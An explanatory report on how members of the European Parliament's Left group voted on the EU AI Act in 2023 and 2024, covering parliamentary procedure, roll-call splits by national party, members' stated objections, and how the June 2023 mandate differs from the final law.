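# How The Left group voted on the EU AI Act in June 2023 and March 2024

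## What was Parliament deciding in June 2023 and in March 2024?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) voted on it twice in full session. On 14 June 2023 they settled Parliament's position for negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states' governments. On 13 March 2024 they approved the law that came out of those negotiations. Large majorities voted in favour both times. The Left group mostly opposed the law in March, with 21 of its members voting against it, 4 voting for it and 4 abstaining.

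The Act works much like product-safety law. It puts duties on the companies that build AI systems and the organisations that use them professionally, and the duties grow with the risk. It bans some uses outright. *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a European Parliament press release of 13 March 2024, lists among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. High-risk systems, such as those for hiring, education, border control or policing, may go on the market only if they meet requirements that include reducing risks, keeping logs and ensuring human oversight. Deepfake generators and similar systems are subject only to transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems such as spam filters have no duties. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules on copyright and on disclosing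 training content, with extra duties for the most powerful.

Remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features, falls under more than one of these headings. The Act generally bans police from using it live but allows exceptions, with prior authorisation, for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. It classifies identification from recordings as high-risk.

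### From proposal to law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The EU's governments agreed their position unanimously on 6 December 2022, according to the Council of the European Union's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023). In Parliament, two committees shared the work: Internal Market and Consumer Protection, and Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs. Their two rapporteurs, one from each committee, were responsible for steering the text through Parliament. They were Brando Benifei, an Italian from the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal group Renew.

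The committees voted jointly on their version on 11 May 2023. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) list 83 members for, 7 against and 12 abstaining. (Parliament's press release that day, which Civic Space Watch's *European Parliament* reproduces, gave 84 for, but the names add up to 83.)

A month later the plenary, the full assembly of MEPs, adopted the negotiating mandate by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. According to *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*, from the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, negotiations opened the same evening in the trilogue, the closed talks in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission work out a common text. The negotiators met in June, July, September, October and December. The European Parliament's timeline of the law, *Artificial intelligence act*, dates their provisional agreement to 9 December 2023. The final round lasted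 more than 37 hours.

The two committees approved the agreement on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* reported. The plenary approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council adopted the Act on 21 May, and it entered into force on 1 August, with most of its duties due to apply in stages over the following years. Parliament and the Council amended it in summer 2026, chiefly to postpone the high-risk duties, but neither earlier vote concerned those changes.

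### Amendments in June, one finished text in March

MEPs had far more to choose between in June than in March. Under Rule 59 of Parliament's Rules of Procedure (European Parliament, 2021), members vote first on amendments and then on the whole draft as amended. They normally vote on the committees' amendments together, but a political group or a minimum number of members can request a separate vote on any of them. Such a group or number of members can also table its own amendments.

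HowTheyVote.eu's *Amendments* (2023), a page on a site that republishes Parliament's voting records, lists 28 separate votes in June before the final one. Ten of them concerned Article 5, which contains the bans. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, tabled amendments to let the police use live biometric identification in exceptional cases, as the Commission had proposed, but Parliament rejected them. A member with strong views on facial recognition could therefore vote on that issue separately before voting on the text as a whole.

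In the final vote in June, MEPs adopted an opening position for negotiations, which had no legal force. The minutes, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), show that after MEPs approved the amended proposal, Tudorache asked them to send it back to committee for negotiations with the other institutions. They agreed, which kept Parliament's first reading open. A member could consistently support the position as a good basis for talks and still reject the result.

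In March 2024 Parliament voted once on the whole text, because under Rule 59 a provisional agreement takes priority and goes to a single vote. The record for that day labels it "Accord provisoire - Am 808". The agreement had an amendment number because Parliament was formally still amending the Commission's 2021 proposal, and the whole agreement was one long amendment to it. The Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026) describes the same procedure for the later amending law, where the chairs of the two committees tabled the agreed text as a single compromise amendment. According to a footnote in the resolution of 13 March, the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the new position replaces the amendments of 14 June 2023.

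In March 2024, a member who liked the ban on social scoring but disliked the police exceptions could no longer vote for one and against the other. They had to accept both, reject both or abstain. The March vote is therefore a poor guide to what members thought of any particular article. This is the main reason a different vote in March doesn't necessarily show a change of mind, and the text had also changed since June 2023.

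Rule 59 allowed a group to ask Parliament to vote on amendments instead of holding a single vote. The right-wing group Patriots for Europe tabled such a motion when the amending law came up in June 2026. If Parliament had rejected the agreement in March 2024, its President would have set a new deadline for amendments and members would have voted again at a later sitting, so a vote against the agreement was not, procedurally, a vote for having no AI law.

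In practice the difference between the two was small. In a letter of 2 February 2024, the Council had promised to approve Parliament's position if it matched the agreement, but it had made no such promise about any other text. European elections were due in June, so a defeat would probably have pushed the Act into the next Parliament. Time was already so short that MEPs voted on a version that the EU's legal linguists had not finished checking, as Agence Europe (2024) noted two days before the vote.

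### The Left and its hold on its members

The Left, also known as GUE/NGL after its older name (European United Left/Nordic Green Left), was an alliance of national parties with 37 MEPs in March 2024. Its main delegations were La France Insoumise from France, Die Linke from Germany and Syriza from Greece. Some countries had more than one party in the group, such as Spain, with Podemos and Izquierda Unida, and Portugal, with the Left Bloc and the Communist Party. Manon Aubry of La France Insoumise and Martin Schirdewan of Die Linke were the group's co-presidents.

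Parliament requires fairly little of such an alliance. Its Rules of Procedure of May 2023 (European Parliament, 2023) set a minimum of 23 members from at least a quarter of the member states. Members must share a political affinity and sign a declaration of common aims, but Parliament does not normally examine whether the affinity is real.

No group can order its members to vote a certain way. Under Rule 2, MEPs exercise their mandate freely and may not take binding instructions, and Rule 186 makes the right to vote personal. A group can recommend how to vote and try to persuade its members. It can also do things a single member cannot, such as table plenary amendments and demand roll calls. National parties usually have more influence over MEPs because they decide who stands at the next election, which in March 2024 was three months away. When a group of this kind splits, it is worth checking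 whether the votes divide by party or country before attributing the split to individual conscience.

None of the six members who took part for The Left in the joint committee vote of May 2023 supported the draft mandate. Cornelia Ernst (Germany), Kateřina Konečná (Czechia), Anne-Sophie Pelletier (France) and Miguel Urbán Crespo (Spain) voted against it, and Malin Björk (Sweden) and José Gusmão (Portugal) abstained. All eleven voting members from Greens/EFA (the Greens and their regionalist and Pirate allies) and all 23 from S&D supported it. The Left's committee members thus had reservations about the Act well before the trilogue.

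### How to read the record

Parliament takes the final vote on a report by roll call, so the minutes list each voter by name and group, under a plus sign for votes in favour, a minus sign for votes against and a zero for abstentions. Both plenary votes on the Act carry the same report number, A9-0188/2023, but readers can tell them apart by date.

Both votes needed a majority of the votes cast. Parliament counts only votes for and against, so abstentions did not affect the result. (Where the EU treaties require a majority of all members, abstaining has the same effect as voting against.) The Act won about 95% of the votes for and against in June and 92% in March. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives 85% for March because it includes abstentions in the total.

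Neither result was close enough for The Left to change it. In March, the law would still have passed by 523 to 182 if all the abstainers and the 87 MEPs who did not vote had opposed it. Members of The Left who abstained or voted against were taking a public position, with no realistic prospect of stopping the law. That probably made it easier to vote against a law they partly liked.

Not voting is different from abstaining, and less informative. A member who abstained took part and chose neither side, while one who did not vote may have been ill, travelling, busy elsewhere or deliberately absent, and the roll call does not record why. Eight of The Left's 37 members did not vote in March, and it would be wrong to count them on either side.

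Members who press the wrong button or miss a vote can tell Parliament afterwards how they meant to vote, and the published record notes this beneath the roll call. These corrections don't change the result, which is based on the votes cast while voting was open. Under Rule 193, the President's decision on whether an announced result is valid is final. HowTheyVote.eu's group figures for March add up exactly to the totals of 523 for, 46 against and 49 abstentions, so they also show the votes as cast. A later correction is good evidence of what a member wanted, but it should be listed separately from the vote cast.

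To find the reasons for a vote, one has to read the explanations of vote. Rule 194 allows any member to speak for up to one minute or submit up to 200 words, and gives a group up to two minutes. These statements are voluntary and may address only the single or final vote on an item, so members could not use them to explain the 28 earlier votes in June.

A last tool is the agreement index, which political scientists use to measure how united a group was in one vote. Let T be the number of members who voted, abstentions included, and M the size of the largest of the three camps (for, against, abstaining). The index is

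(M − ½(T − M)) / T

The index takes the number of members in the largest camp, subtracts half the number outside it, and divides the result by the number voting. It is 1 if all members vote alike and 0 if they split evenly three ways. In May 2023, four of The Left's six committee members were in the largest camp, so the index was (4 − 1) / 6, or 0.5.

The index treats votes for, votes against and abstentions as equally far apart. A group split evenly between for and against scores 0.25, the same as one split evenly between for and abstaining, although most people would call the first split much deeper. The index also doesn't show which way a group voted, since unanimous opposition and unanimous support both score 1. And because T leaves out everyone who did not vote, a group can look more united than it is if its dissenters stay away.

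## How did The Left's members vote, and where did they split?

In committee on 11 May 2023, four members of The Left voted against the draft mandate and two abstained. All six came from different national parties or lists. Those voting against were Ernst of Die Linke, Konečná of the Communist Party of Bohemia and Moravia, Pelletier, who had stood for La France Insoumise, and Urbán Crespo, who had stood for the Spanish alliance Unidas Podemos. Björk of Sweden's Left Party and Gusmão of Portugal's Left Bloc abstained. The Left cast four of the seven votes against, according to the European Parliament roll call.

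The six were a small sample of the group's 37 members, but they had taken part in the committee stage, and five of them voted against the finished law ten months later.

### June 2023

How The Left's members voted in the final vote of 14 June 2023 remains unconfirmed. Parliament recorded the vote by name, but the results are in a separate annex to its *Minutes* (2023). The minutes themselves do not break down the vote by group, and press reports such as Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) give only the total for the whole chamber.

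That total doesn't show how The Left split. The 28 opponents might have included most of the group's voters or none of them, and so might the 93 abstainers. The committee vote is also a poor guide, because two of the six members had changed position by March 2024, in opposite directions, and either could have done so in June.

The amendments The Left tabled for that sitting are also unconfirmed. HowTheyVote.eu identifies each of the 28 votes before the final one by amendment number, part of the text or both, but does not list the amendments' authors or the vote results. Twenty-two were on amendments numbered 772 or higher, which groups or members had tabled for the plenary. Most of the rest were separate votes on the committees' amendments.

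The plenary amendments covered more than the bans in Article 5. One concerned the exemption for military AI in Article 2. Another would have deleted Article 10(5), which let developers process sensitive data to correct bias, and a third would have deleted Article 54, which let them reuse personal data in regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments).

The amendments' numbers are weak evidence of who wrote them. Groups usually submit their amendments as a batch, and numbers 774 to 789 account for 14 of the votes, so a single group may have tabled that whole run. But neither the list nor the amendments' subject matter identifies the group. Amendment 776, for instance, was identical to amendment 790, which suggests that two sets of authors wanted the same change.

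Table.Media reported the next day that the plenary had made no changes to the committees' version. Any amendments The Left tabled therefore failed or never came to a vote.

The defeated proposals included measures on complaints and representation for people whose rights had been violated. The European Civic Forum, in *A missed opportunity* (2023), criticised MEPs that day for rejecting them. These were probably the two amendments that would have added new articles after Article 68, where the committees had put their own provisions on remedies. The Forum's statement does not indicate whether the amendments came from The Left or another group.

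### March 2024, by national party

Of the 29 members of The Left who took part in the vote on the finished law on 13 March 2024, 4 voted for, 21 voted against and 4 abstained. Both co-presidents, Manon Aubry and Martin Schirdewan, voted against. The group held about 5% of the seats in Parliament but cast nearly half of the 46 votes against the law.

The votes in the table below come from the European Parliament roll call, which gives only surnames and political groups. The party labels come from outside that record and are less certain. "List" in the table means the list on which the members stood in 2019, since some belonged to a smaller party within an alliance or later left the party.

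| Country | Party or list | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Unidas Podemos list | | Caro Maya, Rodríguez Palop, Sanz Selva, Urbán Crespo, Villanueva Ruiz | |
| France | La France Insoumise list | | Aubry, Chaibi, Mesure, Omarjee, Pelletier | |
| France | Republican and Socialist Left | Maurel | | |
| Germany | Die Linke | | Ernst, Schirdewan | Michels, Scholz |
| Portugal | Left Bloc | | Gusmão, Matias | |
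| Portugal | Portuguese Communist Party | | Pereira, Pimenta Lopes | |
| Ireland | Independents 4 Change | | Daly, Wallace | |
| Ireland | Independent | | Flanagan | |
| Ireland | Sinn Féin | | | MacManus |
| Belgium | Workers' Party of Belgium | | Botenga | |
| Czechia | Communist Party of Bohemia and Moravia | | Konečná | |
| Greece | Syriza list | | | Papadimoulis |
| Sweden | Left Party | Björk | | |
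| Denmark | Red-Green Alliance | Villumsen | | |
| Netherlands | Party for the Animals | Hazekamp | | |

The nationalities match the country totals at HowTheyVote.eu, which show four Portuguese votes and one Belgian vote against the law. The Left's members cast all five.

The group split mostly along party lines. Of the six parties or lists with more than one member voting, five voted unanimously against: Unidas Podemos, La France Insoumise, the Left Bloc, the Portuguese Communists and Independents 4 Change.

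In two of the three countries whose members split, they did so along party lines. Of the six French members who voted, only Emmanuel Maurel supported the Act. He had stood on the same list as the other five but belonged to a different party, the small Republican and Socialist Left. Among the Irish members, Chris MacManus of Sinn Féin abstained, while the other three, none of them from his party, voted against.

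Die Linke is the exception. Ernst and group co-president Schirdewan voted against the law, Martina Michels and Helmut Scholz abstained, and Özlem Demirel did not vote. Half of the party's voting members therefore did not vote with the co-president. The disagreement was fairly mild, though, since nobody in the delegation voted for the law.

Each of the four supporters was the only voter from their party, so none of them broke with a party colleague. For the same reason, it is unclear from the roll call whether their votes reflected party policy or a personal decision. Three of the four came from Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands. Nobody in the group from Spain, Portugal or Greece voted for the Act.

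The Left was divided in March 2024, but a clear majority voted the same way. The group's agreement index was (21 − ½ × 8) / 29, or about 0.59, slightly above the 0.5 for its committee members in May 2023.

### Did these members oppose every compromise?

The 21 votes against may partly reflect a habit among some members of The Left of rejecting most laws that come out of a trilogue, whatever the subject. The roll call immediately before the AI Act allows a rough test, because it was also on a provisional agreement, the European Media Freedom Act, which protects journalists and media independence.

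The Left split differently on the media law, with 21 members for, 3 against and 8 abstaining. Ten of the 21 members who opposed the AI Act had just voted for the media law, so habit does little to explain their opposition. The ten were the five from La France Insoumise's list, the two from the Left Bloc, Ernst and Schirdewan from Germany, and María Eugenia Rodríguez Palop from Spain. Ernst later told Parliament that she had meant to abstain on the media law.

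Konečná and the two Portuguese Communists voted against both the AI Act and the media law. The remaining eight opponents of the AI Act had abstained on the media law, so they were at least reluctant about both. These were the other four Spanish members, the three Irish members who voted against the AI Act, and Marc Botenga of Belgium.

All eight members who supported the AI Act or abstained on it had voted for the media law. Their milder position on AI may partly reflect a greater general willingness to accept compromises, so the split may not be entirely about AI, though a single comparison can't establish this.

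The group was also a little more united on the AI Act than on the media law, where its agreement index was 0.48. So its split on the AI Act wasn't unusually deep for that day, although the group was unanimous or nearly unanimous on the two less contentious votes that followed.

### The eight who did not vote

Eight members of the group cast no vote on the AI Act. Five took part in none of the day's first five roll calls and were probably absent when voting began. The other three, Demirel and the Greek members Konstantinos Arvanitis and Stelios Kouloglou, voted in the two roll calls before the AI Act and the two after it.

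These three were evidently present that day, so they may have sat out the vote on purpose. They also knew how to amend the record, since all three told Parliament that they had meant to vote differently in the first roll call of the day, and Demirel did the same for the second. The published record includes corrections and voting intentions submitted in the two weeks after the session, but none of the three announced an intention on the AI Act.

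This makes a deliberate choice somewhat more likely but is far from proof. Members of other groups, such as Magdalena Adamowicz and Lena Düpont of the EPP, also voted just before and just after the AI Act without voting on it. A member may step out for a minute or fail to press the button in time, and may not think the missed vote worth correcting when the result is so lopsided.

Dimitrios Papadimoulis, the only Greek member of the group who took part, abstained, so none of the Greek members voted for or against. If Arvanitis and Kouloglou deliberately missed the vote, the Greek members were even more hesitant than the table suggests.

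No member of The Left corrected a vote on the AI Act, so the count remained 4 in favour, 21 against and 4 abstentions. If the eight members who did not vote had all voted against, the group's agreement index would have risen to 0.68. If they had all abstained, it would have fallen to 0.35. Their votes could not have changed the group's overall position, because the 21 opponents were already a majority of its 37 members.

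### Who changed position

Only the six members who voted in committee have a confirmed vote from before March 2024, so only their positions can be compared over time. Four of them, Ernst, Konečná, Pelletier and Urbán Crespo, voted against the Act both times.

Of the two members who had abstained in committee, Björk joined the group's small minority in voting for the final law. Gusmão voted against it, as did his Left Bloc colleague Marisa Matias and the rest of the group's Portuguese members.

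The two texts differed, so neither move necessarily reflects a change of mind about AI regulation. Still, the comparison suggests that very few of the group's early critics came to support the trilogue text. Of the six members who had withheld support in May 2023, one supported it, and none of those who had voted against the draft switched to supporting the text or abstaining.

The June roll call would show whether Björk already supported the Act before the trilogue and whether Gusmão turned against it only afterwards. It would also give an earlier vote for each of the 23 members who voted in March but not in committee, if they took part in June. Without that record, it is unsafe to say that the group as a whole hardened or softened its position between the two plenary votes.

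### Could The Left have changed the result?

If all 37 members of The Left had voted against the Act in March 2024, it would still have passed by 519 votes to 62. The group's four supporters, four abstainers and eight non-voters would have joined the opposition. To defeat the Act, 239 of its 523 supporters would have had to vote against it, more than six times The Left's membership.

The same holds for the earlier votes. In committee, the draft would have passed by 83 to 9 if Björk and Gusmão had joined the four opponents. The group's breakdown isn't needed to show this for June. Assuming that 37 members of The Left all voted for the mandate gives them the most influence over the result. If they had all voted against it instead, Parliament would still have adopted it by 462 to 65.

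The Left's votes might have made a difference to some of the amendments voted on separately in June, because majorities on a single article can be much narrower than on a whole law. One possible example is the defeat of the EPP's attempt to let the police use live facial recognition. Checking this would require the tally for each amendment and the group's votes on it.

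## What reasons did The Left's members give, and do they fit the texts?

The members of The Left who explained their opposition to the AI Act objected mainly to police facial recognition, weak protection for migrants, and too much freedom for technology companies and security services. Most of these objections fit the final law. Some also applied to the June 2023 mandate, while others arose in the trilogue. The reasons of the eight members who voted for the law or abstained in March 2024 are unconfirmed because none of them spoke in either plenary debate.

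### What they said in June 2023

Three of the group's members spoke in the debate on 13 June 2023, the day before the vote (European Parliament, *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)*, 2023). Konečná, who spoke for the group, concentrated on work and education. In her view, systems that help decide who is hired, dismissed or admitted to education are always high-risk, but the draft did not automatically classify them that way. She also wanted to ban using AI to monitor employees without their consent.

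Konečná said that she and Ernst had tabled amendments, and that she could not support the draft unless Parliament adopted them. Her statement does not identify the amendments. The plenary made no changes to the committees' version, so she presumably voted against the mandate or abstained, but only the roll call could confirm this.

Ernst called for a complete ban on facial recognition, both live and from recordings. She said that "we" would not agree to any law that helped to perfect human rights violations at the EU's external borders. She wanted strict regulation because she thought AI could either improve the world or deepen its divisions.

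Clare Daly, of Ireland's Independents 4 Change, was more sceptical of the technology itself. She expected AI to serve surveillance and control, and she found its use in courts and in the war in Ukraine frightening. But she also defended the draft on one point, criticising the EPP for going back on the committee compromise by trying to reopen the ban on live facial recognition. She did not say how she would vote on the text as a whole.

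### What they said in March 2024

Konečná again spoke for the group in the debate of 12 March 2024 (European Parliament, *Verbatim report of proceedings*, 2024). She accused the Commission's president of wanting to be first at any cost. She said the text allowed biometric surveillance and put the profits of the richest above safety. She said she rejected it and would rather the EU come second than tell the world that spying on citizens was acceptable.

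Ernst was more positive. She welcomed better protection for employees but objected that a long list of exceptions had greatly weakened Parliament's ban on live facial recognition. She also criticised the lack of bans on AI in migration and border control.

Sandra Pereira of the Portuguese Communist Party likewise said that a long list of exceptions legitimised practices the law should have limited. She also expected profit-driven companies to use AI to exploit workers, and she called for shorter hours, higher wages and a lower retirement age to accompany it. A product-safety law could not have delivered those changes, so no likely outcome of the trilogue would have fully satisfied her.

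Ernst gave a similarly mixed verdict in *Strasbourg Focus* (2024), The Left's press briefing for that week, calling the law "a missed opportunity". The briefing did not state how the group would vote on the law, although Villumsen wrote in the same document that "we" would vote against a report on vehicle emissions.

The group's own statements were harsher and put more emphasis on corporate influence. The group called the law "a big win for Big Tech" in the title of a podcast episode released on 7 March, Look Left's *The EU’s AI Act* (2024). Brussels Signal's *‘Digital enforcer’ Breton takes a bow as European Parliament approves AI Act* quoted the group as saying after the vote that the EU had rushed to be first and had put Big Tech's interests above citizens' safety. The group also blamed the member states for national security exemptions and said that the many exceptions severely undermined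 the law's positive elements. The news site Nordot also quoted the group's objection that companies would judge for themselves whether their systems were high-risk.

### What changed between the two texts

The table compares the June 2023 mandate with the final law, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, as Parliament approved it in March 2024.

| Issue | June 2023 mandate | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification in public places | Complete ban | Ban on police use, with exceptions |
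| Biometric identification from recordings | Ban, except for serious crimes and with a court's prior approval | High-risk use, with approval from a court or an administrative authority |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education only |
| Predicting who will commit a crime | Ban on predictions based on profiling or personality traits | Ban only if the prediction rests solely on these |
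| Companies that consider a listed system not to be high-risk | Must notify an authority, which has three months to object | Must document their assessment and register the system |
| National security | No general exclusion; only military systems are outside the law | Systems used exclusively for national security are outside the law |

On each of these issues, the final law gave authorities or companies more freedom than the mandate did. That supports the group's general complaint about the trilogue, but it doesn't show that the law was worse than having none.

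### Facial recognition

Ernst's complaint about live facial recognition is accurate. Under Article 5 of the final law, police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime.

These exceptions resemble those in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which the EPP had tried to restore in June, but they are somewhat narrower. The Commission's version covered suspects in 32 kinds of offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The final law shortens the list of offences and raises that threshold to four years.

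Supporters of the law replied that it still ended indiscriminate surveillance. Sergey Lagodinsky of the Greens argued this in the March debate, though he admitted he would have preferred a complete ban. Under the Act, the police can use live identification only if their country has passed a law allowing it, and they normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. The Act's exceptions therefore don't give any police force new powers, which weakens Pereira's claim that they legitimise the practice.

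The two sides also meant different things by mass surveillance. The law allows the police to look only for specific people, but a camera used to find one suspect still has to scan the face of everyone who passes. Limiting the permitted targets therefore does little to address an objection to the scanning itself.

When Ernst objected in June to the rules on recordings, he was objecting to part of Parliament's own compromise. The committees had banned identification from recordings except for serious crimes and with judicial authorisation, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council*. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reports that the EPP had obtained this exception in the committee negotiations.

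The trilogue then loosened the rule further. The final law doesn't limit searches of recordings to serious crimes, and in some cases the police can request approval up to 48 hours after starting a search. It still forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person.

### Migrants, emotion recognition and predictive policing

The Left's objection on migration applied to both texts. Parliament's June mandate treated many uses of AI in asylum and border control, including border surveillance and migration forecasts, as high-risk but banned few of them. Civil society groups noticed this immediately. Access Now's *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023) welcomed a much-improved text but said it left out migrants at the borders, and Amnesty International's *EU* (2023) made the same criticism. Aszódi, of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, praised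 the limits on facial recognition but thought Parliament had failed some of the people who most needed protection.

The trilogue widened the gap. The June ban on emotion recognition would have covered border guards and the police, but the final one doesn't. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act drama*, published during the final negotiations, said that member states were willing to accept, among other uses, systems that supposedly read asylum seekers' emotions. After the March vote, the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's *A dangerous precedent* (2024) said that the law created a separate legal framework for police, migration and national security authorities.

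That description has some basis. For example, authorities must register their high-risk policing and migration systems, but in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. Tudorache told Parliament that it had added prohibitions, including on migration and border management. But the final law mostly treats such systems as high-risk and sets requirements for them, whereas Ernst asked for bans.

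Ernst's briefing was less accurate on predictive policing, which she said the law allowed as a high-risk use. The final law bans using only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a particular person will commit a crime. It allows systems that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime, and it doesn't generally ban forecasts of where crime will happen. Benifei overstated the ban when he told Parliament that an algorithm could no longer predict whether a specific person would commit a crime.

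She also criticised the law for allowing AI lie detectors. The June text was ambiguous about these, because it banned emotion recognition in policing but listed polygraphs as high-risk systems where other laws permitted them.

### Who decides what is high-risk?

The group was right that companies make the first decision about whether their systems are high-risk, but that was already largely true of the June 2023 text. Both texts list sensitive uses, such as hiring and education, and let a company argue that its system is not high-risk even if its use is on the list.

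Under the mandate, a listed system counted as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A company that believed its system posed no such risk had to notify a national authority, and could be fined if it misclassified the system and started selling it before the deadline for objections. The trilogue removed the notification requirement. Under Article 6 of the final law, the company must record its reasoning and register the system. Authorities can check the system later and fine the company if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

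In exchange, the final law defines the exemption more tightly. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect departures from earlier decisions or do preparatory work. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

This last rule addresses much of Konečná's objection from June. Software that ranks job applicants or recommends whom to dismiss usually evaluates people from their personal data, which is profiling under EU law. Many of the systems she described are therefore automatically high-risk under the final law, although they weren't under the mandate. The trilogue probably improved this part of the text from her point of view, although it weakened advance supervision.

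Her objection to workplace monitoring still applied in March, because neither text requires employees' consent. Benifei had told Parliament in June that employers would have to discuss new AI systems with trade unions, but the final law requires them only to inform workers and their representatives about high-risk systems. It also lets member states adopt rules more favourable to workers and keeps the ban on emotion recognition at work. That may be why Ernst welcomed the workplace provisions while regretting much of the rest.

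### National security

The national security exclusion entered the law during the trilogue. The Commission and Parliament had excluded only military systems, while the Council's position also excluded national security. Article 2 of the final law follows the Council and applies the exclusion to private companies as well as public agencies.

The exclusion probably removed some cases that the June text would have covered. Its supporters could point to the EU treaties, which leave national security to each member state, and even the June text could not have regulated everything intelligence services do. But the treaties don't put every activity with a security purpose beyond EU law. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy rules applied when governments required telecoms companies to hand over data for national security.

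The exemption covers only systems used "exclusively" for national security, so the Act still applies if the police use the same system for ordinary law enforcement. But a government could label a system as national security to avoid the rules, and outsiders might find this hard to check. This was one of the group's best-founded objections to the final text, and the group could not have raised it against the mandate.

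### Did the law favour Big Tech?

The evidence for this objection is mixed. The Left could point to two changes that helped large companies. The committees' version treated the recommendation systems of very large online platforms as high-risk, as Agence Europe reported in May 2023, but the final law does not. The mandate also required the developers of all foundation models, the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT, to assess and reduce risks. The final law limits those duties to the most powerful models and mainly requires documentation and transparency from the rest.

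However, the strictest duties still fall on the companies that build the most powerful models, and those are mostly the companies the group had in mind. The maximum fine for model developers also rose, from €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover in the committees' version to €15 million or 3%. Svenja Hahn, who spoke for Renew in March, also thought the law might favour Big Tech, but because large companies could handle its bureaucracy more easily than small ones.

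The group's podcast description said that the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had come to Brussels when Parliament tried to rein them in. Petar Vitanov of the S&D acknowledged the heavy lobbying, calling the Act one of the most lobbied pieces of legislation, but said that Parliament had held its ground.

Lobbying alone doesn't show whose interests prevailed. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which tracks corporate influence on the EU, published a statement with the German group LobbyControl. In it, LobbyControl's Felix Duffy blamed weaker rules on the German government's closeness to Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, which suggests that governments were also protecting domestic industry. In the same statement, Bram Vranken, Ernst's fellow guest on the podcast, called the law an important tool for protecting fundamental rights, a less dismissive view than the podcast's title.

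Konečná also objected that companies could test AI on the public "on our streets or online" under certain conditions, as quoted by Nordot. The final law allows companies to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside the supervised sandboxes, an option that came from the Council. They need an authority's approval, which they can receive by default if it doesn't reply within 30 days, and they generally need participants' informed consent. Her description was accurate, but her conclusion that the law put citizens' safety aside didn't account for these requirements.

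### Was a weaker law better than none?

Supporters mainly replied that the law gave people new protections. Benifei listed bans on unacceptable practices, a duty to assess the effects of some systems on fundamental rights, and rights to an explanation and collective redress. Nordot also mentioned a right to complain about the misuse of AI. Most of what Benifei described was new, although EU data-protection law already required some impact assessments and restricted fully automated decisions.

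Some of these protections were also weaker than in the June mandate. The mandate would have required nearly every organisation using a high-risk system to assess its impact on fundamental rights. The final law requires this mainly of public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. It kept the right to complain to an authority, but dropped the mandate's specific right to challenge that authority in court.

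Civil society groups largely shared The Left's reading of the text. Vieth-Ditlmann and Aszódi (2024), in *EU Parliament votes on AI Act*, credited the law with basic safeguards, including mandatory rights assessments, but saw glaring loopholes that member states would have to close. Amnesty International's *EU* was more negative, calling the protections limited, especially for migrants. These groups were not neutral, since they had campaigned for many of the same bans as The Left, but their agreement does show that the criticism was not just a party position.

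The main disagreement was over what to compare the law with. Konečná compared it with the protections she wanted, while Lagodinsky compared it with an unregulated "AI Wild West" and found it much better. They could therefore vote differently even if both read the articles correctly.

Members of The Left sometimes saw a case for a weak compromise. In the group's March briefing, Marisa Matias of the Left Bloc called a deal on industrial emissions deeply disappointing but a slight improvement on existing law, and she was wary of helping conservatives who opposed even that. The next day, she voted against the AI Act. The same reasoning could have led an MEP to abstain on the AI Act or vote for it.

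### The members whose reasons are unconfirmed

That reasoning might explain why Björk, Villumsen, Hazekamp and Maurel supported the law, and why MacManus, Scholz, Michels and Papadimoulis abstained, but there is no direct evidence that it does. The group's briefing gives no reasons for any of their votes, and the press quoted only arguments against the law from the group's statement after the vote.

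A week after the vote, members of Scholz and Michels's party, Die Linke, tabled a motion in the German parliament to ban biometric facial recognition in public places. The motion, *Anonymität erhalten* (Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues, 2024), also described the AI Act as an urgently needed legal basis. Holding both views could lead someone to abstain, but Ernst also saw merits in the law and voted against it. The motion shows that Die Linke politicians could value the Act while opposing facial recognition, but it doesn't explain why Scholz and Michels abstained.

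## How did The Left compare with the Greens and the Socialists?

In March 2024, nearly all Greens/EFA and S&D members voted for the AI Act, while most of The Left opposed it. The three groups had argued for similar limits on facial recognition in 2023. By March 2024, they disagreed mainly about whether a law with weaker limits was worth having.

### The votes side by side

Each cell lists votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The committee figures come from the European Parliament's May 2023 roll call, and the March figures come from its roll call on the day of that vote.

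| Vote | The Left | Greens/EFA | S&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committees, 11 May 2023 | 0 / 4 / 2 | 11 / 0 / 0 | 23 / 0 / 0 |
| Plenary, 14 June 2023 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Plenary, 13 March 2024 | 4 / 21 / 4 | 58 / 6 / 0 | 129 / 0 / 1 |

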